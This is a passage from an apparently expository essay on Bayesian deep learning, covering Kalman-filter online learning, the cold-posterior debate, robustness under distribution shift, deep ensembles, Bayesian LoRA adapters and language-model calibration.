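$$S = x^2\Sigma + R, \qquad K = \frac{x\Sigma}{S}, \qquad \mu_{\text{new}} = \mu + K(y - x\mu), \qquad \Sigma_{\text{new}} = \Sigma - K^2 S$$

Suppose $\mu$, $\Sigma$ and $R$ are all 1, and the example is $x = 2$, $y = 3$. The filter predicts 2, so the error is 1. $S$ is 5 and $K$ is 0.4, which moves the mean to 1.4 and cuts the variance to 0.2. For the next example at $x = 2$, $K$ is only 0.22, so an error of the same size would move the weight about half as far. In ordinary gradient descent, someone has to choose the step size, whereas here it follows from how uncertain the weight still is. If the right weights may drift over time, the filter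 adds a little variance before each update so that it keeps learning.

A neural network's output is a nonlinear function of its weights, so the *extended* Kalman filter uses a linear approximation around the current mean. Memory is a larger problem, because the filter has to store a table of covariances, which record how each weight varies with every other. For a million weights, that table has a trillion entries. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (2025) describes three ways to reduce the memory needed: restrict learning to a small subspace of the weights, compress the table, or treat the last layer separately from the rest.

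### Thompson sampling and neural bandits

A video service that shows a user one video learns whether she liked it, but not whether she would have preferred another. This is a *contextual bandit* problem. The service has to balance showing videos it predicts she will like against trying videos it has little data on.

Thompson sampling uses the posterior to strike this balance. The system draws one setting of the weights from the posterior, acts as though that setting were correct, observes the reward and updates the posterior. Exploration declines automatically as epistemic uncertainty falls. Suppose video A has an estimated reward of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and video B has an estimated reward of 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.2. If the two estimates are independent and normally distributed, B gets the higher draw about 31% of the time. If further trials confirm B's estimate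 of 0.5 and cut its standard deviation to 0.02, B gets the higher draw only about 3% of the time.

In *Efficient Online Bayesian Inference for Neural Bandits*, Duran-Martin, Kara and Murphy (2021) combined Thompson sampling with an extended Kalman filter in a subspace. They started from a reference setting of the weights and allowed changes only along a limited number of directions. With a million weights and, say, 200 directions, the covariance matrix shrinks from a trillion numbers to 40,000, although the system must also store the directions. The smaller matrix let them handle networks with about one million parameters.

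Duran-Martin, Murphy and their colleagues tested the subspace filter on the Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown benchmark, on handwritten digits and on a recommender system. The strongest method in the original Showdown was "neural linear", which is Bayesian only about the final layer and keeps all past data so that new training doesn't erase what the network learned earlier. The subspace filter doesn't store past data, and its memory use stays constant however long it runs. They report good results on all three tests, with much less memory and time than most competitors. They acknowledge that the known optimality of Thompson sampling no longer holds when the posterior is approximated, and they leave new guarantees to future work.

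### A simpler Bayesian update

The extended Kalman filter and variational methods both approximate the posterior after each observation. Variational methods choose a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and adjust it to fit the new observation, with a penalty for moving too far from the previous distribution. Doing this properly can take many steps per observation.

Jones and colleagues drop the penalty and take exactly one step from the previous distribution, so the result stays close to it anyway. They use the natural gradient, which measures a step by how much it changes the distribution rather than the numbers that describe it. In simple cases their method, BONG, gives exactly the same answer as Bayes' rule. For example, a starting belief about a coin might be equivalent to having seen one head in two tosses. After a real toss lands heads, both BONG and Bayes' rule update this to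 two heads in three tosses and predict heads with a probability of 2/3.

BONG is only approximate for neural networks, so Murphy and his co-authors tested it by experiment. They combined four update rules, four ways of computing the necessary gradients and three forms of Gaussian, which gives 48 possible combinations. This design can show which ingredient is responsible for a gain, which comparing finished methods usually can't. Using the natural gradient, dropping the penalty and using a linear approximation of the network all improved learning and reduced the computation needed. But the example in Murphy's slides is a network with one layer, so it is weak evidence of how BONG would work on a large one.

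### Resisting corrupted data

Murphy concedes that the filter is sensitive to outliers, and the single-weight example shows how serious this can be. If the mean and variance again start at 1, and a faulty sensor reports $y = 50$ when the filter's prediction was 2, the mean jumps to 20.2. The variance still falls to 0.2 because its formula doesn't contain $y$, so the filter reports less uncertainty than before about an estimate that is now badly wrong.

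In 2024 Murphy, Duran-Martin and six colleagues published a remedy based on generalised Bayes. Their filter, WoLF, gives each observation a weight between 0 and 1 and divides the noise variance $R$ by it. One choice of weight in the Khipu slides is

$$W = \left(1 + \frac{(y - \hat y)^2}{c^2}\right)^{-1/2}$$

where $c$ sets how large an error must be before the filter becomes suspicious. With $c = 1$, the faulty reading gets a weight of about 0.02. The mean moves only to 2.85 and the variance stays at 0.92. In this example no reading, however extreme, can move the mean by more than 2. The price on good data is small, since the earlier observation of $y = 3$ now moves the mean to 1.37 instead of 1.40.

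Murphy illustrates the problem with a tracking task in which each measurement has a 15% chance of being replaced by a value between −50 and 50. He also describes tests in which networks learn online from deliberately corrupted versions of standard datasets, with gradient descent as the baseline. The paper proves that the influence of a single observation is bounded.

WoLF sensibly departs from Bayes' rule, but it can't distinguish a broken sensor from a real change in the world. If the true value has suddenly moved to 50, the filter will also discount the first accurate readings and take longer to catch up. Whoever chooses $c$ has to weigh the risk of trusting bad readings against the risk of responding slowly to real changes.

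### The 2025 work: uncertainty about predictions instead of weights

In *Martingale Posterior Neural Networks for Fast Sequential Decision Making*, the latest paper in this line, Duran-Martin, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2025), with Murphy as last author, work directly with the probability distribution of the next observation rather than a posterior over the weights. They still update the weights with recursions like those of a Kalman filter, but they don't claim that the result is a proper posterior. To choose an action, the system samples a predicted reward for each option and picks the option with the highest. They report that this is 10 to 100 times faster than classical Thompson sampling, with decisions as good or better.

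An earlier version of the paper, *Scalable Generalized Bayesian Online Neural Network Training for Sequential Decision Making* (2025), reports two experiments on the same 60,000 handwritten digits. In the first, the network sees each image once, guesses the digit and then learns the right answer. All the methods did about equally well, and the paper concludes that this task doesn't require a model of uncertainty. In the second, the network learns only whether its guess was right. Over ten runs, the new filters performed best, and two conventional optimizers, AdamW and Muon, performed worst.

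This supports Murphy's view that uncertainty matters most when a system's own choices determine what it gets to learn. But the filters also beat the conventional optimizers when they explored by picking a random action 5% of the time, so part of their advantage must come from learning more from each observation rather than from better exploration.

The main new method, HiLoFi, keeps full covariances for the last layer and compressed ones for the others. On records from a real video recommender, it had the highest average daily reward and the second-lowest running time. In a third set of tests, which involved finding the maximum of an unknown function, a rival method that is Bayesian only about its last layer outperformed HiLoFi but took longer. The paper lists sensitivity to outliers and reliance on hand-chosen settings among the remaining limitations.

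The networks in these tests are small. The recommender has three hidden layers of 50 units, plus a layer that represents the videos. The network for function maximization has three layers of 180 units, or at most about 100,000 weights. The largest size stated in any of these online papers is still the one million parameters from 2021, about a thousandth the size of the largest Plex model.

### The COVID-19 exposure risk score

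The risk score that interrupted Murphy's work on his textbook in 2020 is much simpler than any of these networks, but it led directly to decisions about people. Health authorities had to set its many parameters, such as the weights for an exposure's distance and duration. In 2021 Murphy, Kumar and Serghiou proposed learning these parameters from data on exposures and later infections. They tested this in simulation, where the learned score beat a strong hand-designed one, but the parameters became harder to estimate when many infections went unrecorded or when the assumed model of infection was wrong.

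## Tests and criticism of Bayesian deep learning, from small networks to large models

The main objection to a full posterior over a large network's weights is practical. Nobody can compute it exactly, so researchers approximate it. Some fit a simple distribution around one trained network, which takes little compute but ignores every other region of the weight space. Others draw samples from the posterior, which explores more widely, but each sample is a complete network that they have to find, store and run for every prediction.

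### The cost of one accurate posterior

*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (2021), by Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues at New York University and Google, examined what an accurate posterior predicts, without requiring the method to be practical. The team used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which treats the network's weights as the position of a particle moving over a landscape where lower ground means more probable weights. The algorithm gives the particle a random push, follows it through many small steps and records where it ends up. Each step uses the entire training set, whereas a step of ordinary training uses a small batch.

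Izmailov and colleagues' main image network had 20 layers and learned to sort the small photographs of CIFAR-10 into ten classes. One sample took 70,248 steps, which ran for about an hour on 512 of Google's TPU chips. Getting 720 usable samples took the equivalent of more than 60 million passes through the training data, compared with 500 for ordinary training. They don't recommend the method for practical use.

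Computing power can't solve the problem of the prior. The usual prior gives every weight an independent normal distribution, mainly for convenience. Wenzel, Roth and colleagues (2020), in *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?*, drew random weights from this prior for a similar 20-layer network and ran the resulting networks on the CIFAR-10 training images. A typical network assigned nearly all the images to the same few classes. The prior therefore implies a belief that nobody would hold about images of cats, ships and trucks, though this is hard to see from its formula.

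### Cold posteriors

The same 2020 paper began the best-known dispute in the field. Wenzel and colleagues sampled from a family of posteriors with an adjustable temperature $T$:

$$p_T(\theta \mid D) \propto \bigl(p(D \mid \theta)\, p(\theta)\bigr)^{1/T}$$

At $T = 1$ this is Bayes' rule. When $T$ is below 1, the posterior is called cold, and each observation counts $1/T$ times. In the earlier coin example, three heads gave the loaded coin a probability of 0.85. At $T = 0.5$ those three heads count as six, and the probability rises to 0.97. As $T$ approaches zero, all the probability moves to the best-fitting setting.

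If the model and prior are right, predictions should be best on average at $T = 1$. Wenzel and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 and on a text network that classified IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. For the images, they compared the averaged predictions of 27 sampled networks with those of one conventionally trained network, which had 92.2% accuracy. At $T = 1$ the average did worse than the single network. Below $T = 0.1$ it improved markedly, and it still beat the single network at $T = 0.0001$, where each photograph counts 10,000 times. For the reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2.

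The sampler, which used much less computation than full Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, was one possible cause of the effect. The team therefore tested both samplers on small artificial problems in which $T = 1$ had to be best on average. Their results agreed, and a cold posterior didn't improve predictions with either. Changing the batch size didn't remove the effect on the real datasets, and making a simpler network deeper or wider strengthened it. Wenzel and colleagues suspected the prior but couldn't find a simple replacement that worked. They asked why anyone should want a more accurate approximation to a posterior that predicts badly.

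Izmailov and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. At $T = 1$, their samples clearly beat ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and its harder 100-class version, although they used only 40,960 of the 50,000 training images. The samples also beat a deep ensemble on the film reviews. Of the temperatures tested on the reviews, from 0.03 to 10, $T = 1$ gave the best accuracy and log-likelihood, while 0.3 gave a slightly lower calibration error.

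Much of the disagreement about images comes from data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly flipped and shifted copies of each photograph. Applying Bayes' rule requires knowing how much evidence there is, and a flipped copy is only partly new evidence. Izmailov and colleagues used no augmentation. They also point to a result in the 2020 paper's appendix, where $T = 1$ was close to optimal once augmentation and a layer type that links training examples to one another were removed.

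That doesn't explain the film reviews, for which the 2020 network already had a proper likelihood. There the two teams used different priors as well as different samplers. The prior variance of each weight was 1 in the first study and 1/40 in the second, so a better sampler may not explain all of the difference in results. But Izmailov and colleagues found that their results changed little with the prior's variance.

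Another explanation is that the usual likelihood overstates aleatoric uncertainty. It allows for a good deal of label noise, but the labels in standard image datasets are very clean. On this account, a cold posterior crudely corrects for the flawed likelihood by giving the labels more weight.

Ng, van der Heide and colleagues (2024), in *Temperature Optimization for Bayesian Deep Learning*, speed up the repair by estimating the temperature from the data. For CIFAR-10, their method took 35 minutes to find a temperature and 327 minutes to sample at it, compared with 3,270 minutes for trying ten temperatures in turn. They also warn that lower temperatures are not always better. Researchers in generalised Bayes, who worry more about wrong models and noisy data, often prefer temperatures above 1, which give the evidence less weight. Murphy's outlier-resistant filter similarly gives less weight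 to suspicious observations. Either adjustment may be sensible, but choosing the temperature by how well the model predicts means no longer relying on Bayes' rule to supply the right amount of confidence.

### The failure under distribution shift

Izmailov and colleagues' study defended the Bayesian posterior, but it also produced the most damaging result for a claim about reliability. They tested their networks on CIFAR-10 photographs with 16 kinds of corruption, such as blur, frost and pixelation, at five intensities. For most corruptions, the average of 720 posterior samples was less accurate than a single conventionally trained network. Its calibration and log-likelihood were usually better than the single network's but worse than a deep ensemble's.

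Murphy wants models to represent uncertainty largely because the world differs from the training data. Here the most accurate approximation of the posterior available lost predictive accuracy fastest under those conditions, and a poor approximation can't explain the loss.

Izmailov and colleagues reproduced the failure on handwritten digits. With heavy noise, a conventional network was still right nearly 60% of the time, while a single posterior sample was right about 20% of the time. Samples at $T = 1$ fit the training data less closely than a conventional solution does. Averaging the samples compensates for this on clean images but not on noisy ones. Cooling the posterior to $T = 0.001$ closed the gap on the digits. They expected cooling to help with the corrupted photographs too but hadn't tested it.

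*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021), a follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, gives a more satisfying explanation. Suppose a corner pixel is black, with a value of 0, in every training image. The weight attached to that pixel is always multiplied by zero, so the data don't constrain it and its posterior equals its prior. If noise later raises the pixel to 3 and the prior has a standard deviation of 1, the pixel adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 3 to the calculation. An image can have hundreds of such pixels. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights shrinks the unused weight to zero, so noise in that corner has no effect.

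The Bayesian network's uncertainty about what the corner pixel means is justified, because the data don't show it. The problem is the prior, which allows the pixel to matter a lot. The follow-up proposes priors that keep weights small in directions where the training inputs barely vary, and these improved robustness to many kinds of shift. But using them requires some idea of which shifts to expect, because the corner pixel might matter in another application.

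### Ensembles and larger single networks

Deep ensembles have a better record on shifted data. The standard reference is a 2019 comparison by Ovadia and colleagues, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* *Practical Uncertainty Estimation & Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a 2020 tutorial by Tran, Snoek and Lakshminarayanan, two of whom co-wrote the comparison, summarizes the findings. As the images became more corrupted, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates fell, so the networks made overconfident mistakes. Deep ensembles were consistently among the best methods, especially under shift. Lakshminarayanan had helped introduce deep ensembles in 2017, so this evidence is not wholly independent of the method's inventors, although many later researchers have also used ensembles as the baseline to beat.

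The tutorial also covers *temperature scaling*, which divides a trained network's class scores by one number, chosen on held-out data, before converting them to probabilities. Despite its name, the method is unrelated to the temperature of a posterior. For example, with two classes and scores of 4 and 0, the network gives the first class a probability of 0.98. Dividing the scores by 2 lowers this to 0.88. The ranking of the classes doesn't change, so neither does accuracy. The method takes almost no compute, but a number chosen on familiar data may be wrong for shifted data.

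*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single networks of similar accuracy and found that a larger single network could reproduce the ensemble's gains in uncertainty and robustness. An ensemble's performance on shifted data was also about what one would predict from its accuracy on familiar data. Disagreement among the members, the supposed source of the benefit, contributed little of its own.

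This fits Plex's finding that one larger model tended to beat an ensemble of four smaller ones, and it weakens the argument that averaging provides a kind of reliability that scale cannot. Averaging can still be useful, since someone who already has a good training recipe may find running it five times easier than designing a larger network.

### The case for Bayesian methods in large models

By 2024 the debate had moved to language models. *Bayesian Deep Learning is Needed in the Age of Large-Scale AI*, a position paper by Papamarkou, Skoularidou and colleagues (2024), 25 researchers in all, opens with the example of a standard text code for sulfuric acid. Popular chat assistants of the time very confidently gave wrong answers about it, although the code was on Wikipedia. The paper argues that Bayesian methods could reduce such errors, learn more from small datasets, help choose which data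 to collect and update models as conditions change.

They consider it an open question whether any scalable Bayesian method can outperform deep ensembles. They also concede that if uncertainty estimates cost more than ordinary training, the money might be better spent on a more accurate model. They want more convincing applications to foundation models, which are large models that others adapt to many tasks. They recommend testing on sequential decisions, as Murphy's online experiments do, instead of standard image benchmarks.

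Some of the same authors later said in a post for Neptune, a software company, that they wrote the paper after noticing that the field's annual symposium was attracting fewer junior researchers.

### Bayesian adapters

The most active recent work avoids a posterior over the whole model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common method of fine-tuning, freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction made from two thin matrices:

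$$W = W_0 + BA$$

For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, $W_0$ has about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has eight columns and $A$ has eight rows, the correction has 65,536 weights. A Bayesian adapter puts a distribution over some or all of the correction's weights, draws several samples from it, and averages their predictions. The adapter can represent uncertainty about what the model learned during fine-tuning, but not about what the model learned before fine-tuning.

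Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, fine-tuned a model on MathVerse, a set of mathematical problems with diagrams. Accuracy barely changed, from 50.2% to 51.3%, but the average log loss rose from 1.75 to 4.76 because the model had become much more confident in its wrong answers.

Their benchmark compares six ways of averaging over adapters with ordinary fine-tuning and temperature scaling. The text models have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the models that also take images have 2 to 8 billion. On OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that earlier papers had often used, temperature scaling was about as good as two leading Bayesian methods at every model size. Many of the tests in those papers were poor because the models could already answer most of the questions correctly before fine-tuning. On another standard set of science questions, fine-tuning raised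 accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%.

On a commonsense task, Bayesian adapters gave better probabilities than ordinary fine-tuning when the training set was small, but the advantage disappeared as the set grew. When the team added noise to medical scans, every method lost accuracy. The Bayesian methods still assigned suitably high uncertainty to their mistakes, and temperature scaling again did nearly as well.

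Their strongest result comes from active learning, in which a model chooses the examples that people should label next. Each model started with ten labeled examples and chose ten more per round. All but one of the Bayesian methods ended with better log loss than the alternatives, and the best was ScalaBL, which members of the same team had developed. The Bayesian models chose examples on which their samples disagreed, while the others chose those with the highest overall uncertainty, so some of the gain could come from the selection rule and some from averaging the final predictions.

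Most of the sampling methods need ten passes through the model for each prediction, while temperature scaling needs one. Samplawski and colleagues, who build Bayesian adapters themselves, advise anyone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier to collect a validation set and use temperature scaling.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports stronger results. The method adds about 420,000 parameters and needs 20% more computation to train. On models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, it cut expected calibration error by up to 84% while keeping accuracy competitive. These are best-case figures, and the benchmark suggests that a Bayesian adapter should have to outperform a rescaled ordinary adapter before anyone attributes the improvement to the posterior.

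### Whether sampling can scale

Sampling has become much cheaper since 2021. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in the position paper *The Time for Sampling Is Now!*, say that once ordinary training has found a good starting point, sampling takes about as long again. Earlier methods cost 10 or 100 times as much as training. They collect the following results from recent studies, some of them their own:

| Network | Weights sampled | Measure | Comparison method | Sampling |
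|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, images | 11.2 million | Accuracy | 0.90 (deep ensemble) | 0.91 |
| Vision Transformer, images | 22 million | Accuracy | 0.77 (deep ensemble) | 0.77 |
| Vision Transformer, images | 22 million | Log-likelihood (higher is better) | −0.99 (deep ensemble) | −0.77 |
| Wide convolutional network, images | 73 million | Calibration error | 0.014 (averaged weights) | 0.005 |
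| Llama 3, text | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text (1 is perfect) | 0.80 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 0.95 |
| Llama 3, text | 218 million of 8 billion | Loss on English text (lower is better) | 4.20 (ordinary fine-tuning) | 4.40 |

The image results are good evidence that sampling can improve a model's probabilities even where it hardly changes accuracy. In the language test, sampling was much better than a single fine-tuned model at recognizing unfamiliar text but slightly worse at predicting English. The test didn't include an ordinary ensemble, which might have recognized the unfamiliar text just as well.

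Sommer and Rügamer admit that making predictions with a sampled network can be up to 1,000 times as computationally demanding as with an ordinary one, even when ten processors share the work. They want researchers to compress many samples into a few informative ones. They are also unsure how much a posterior helps with open-ended writing, where many continuations are acceptable and most of the variety does not reflect a lack of knowledge. Their case is stronger for language models used for classification, such as sorting patients by urgency.

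Hauberg is much more sceptical in *Bayesian deep learning*, a lecture at the Technical University of Denmark in August 2026. He accepts the argument for probabilities almost completely, and tells students that "if you are working with non-probabilistic uncertainty, you need a damn good reason". But he doubts the usual ways of getting those probabilities from a posterior over weights. He shows how the Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around a trained network, breaks down in all but tiny networks, and says that other Bayesian approximations follow the same pattern. Researchers often respond by treating only the last layer as uncertain, with results he calls "hit-or-miss".

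Murphy co-wrote *Handbook of Bayesian Deep Learning*, published the same month, with Agostinelli, Aitchison and many others. The book acknowledges in its summary that none of the classical guarantees or algorithms "apply unmodified" to models with millions or billions of parameters. It devotes a separate part to ensembles, alongside sampling and other families of approximate inference.

### Language models' own confidence

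A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training rewards it for getting those probabilities right, so a model with one fixed set of weights can be well calibrated. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report gives the best-known example. The original model, which had no distribution over its weights, had an expected calibration error of 0.007 on a set of multiple-choice questions. After the reinforcement learning that turned it into an assistant, the error rose to 0.074.

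Two other approaches need only the model's answers. A user can ask the model how confident it is, or ask the same question several times and see how often the answers agree. Samplawski and colleagues say these methods are often effective but can't be used to examine uncertainty in the model's parameters. A model that has learned something false may give the same wrong answer every time.

Calibration alone also doesn't stop a model from making things up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (September 2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues consider facts with no pattern to them, such as people's birthdays. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they argue, a model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong after pretraining. The model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but most benchmarks give that zero points, the same as a wrong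 answer, so a model with even a 5% chance of being right scores better on average by guessing.

Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability $p$ then expects to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p$ is greater than $t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs nine points. Compared with a correct answer, abstaining loses one point and an error loses ten. These are the losses of the forager who could consult a botanist, and Murphy's rule for selective prediction gives the same threshold of 0.9. Kalai and colleagues thus apply his decision theory to language models without a posterior over the weights. The model still needs a usable estimate of $p$, and it can get one from a single network, an ensemble or a Bayesian adapter.
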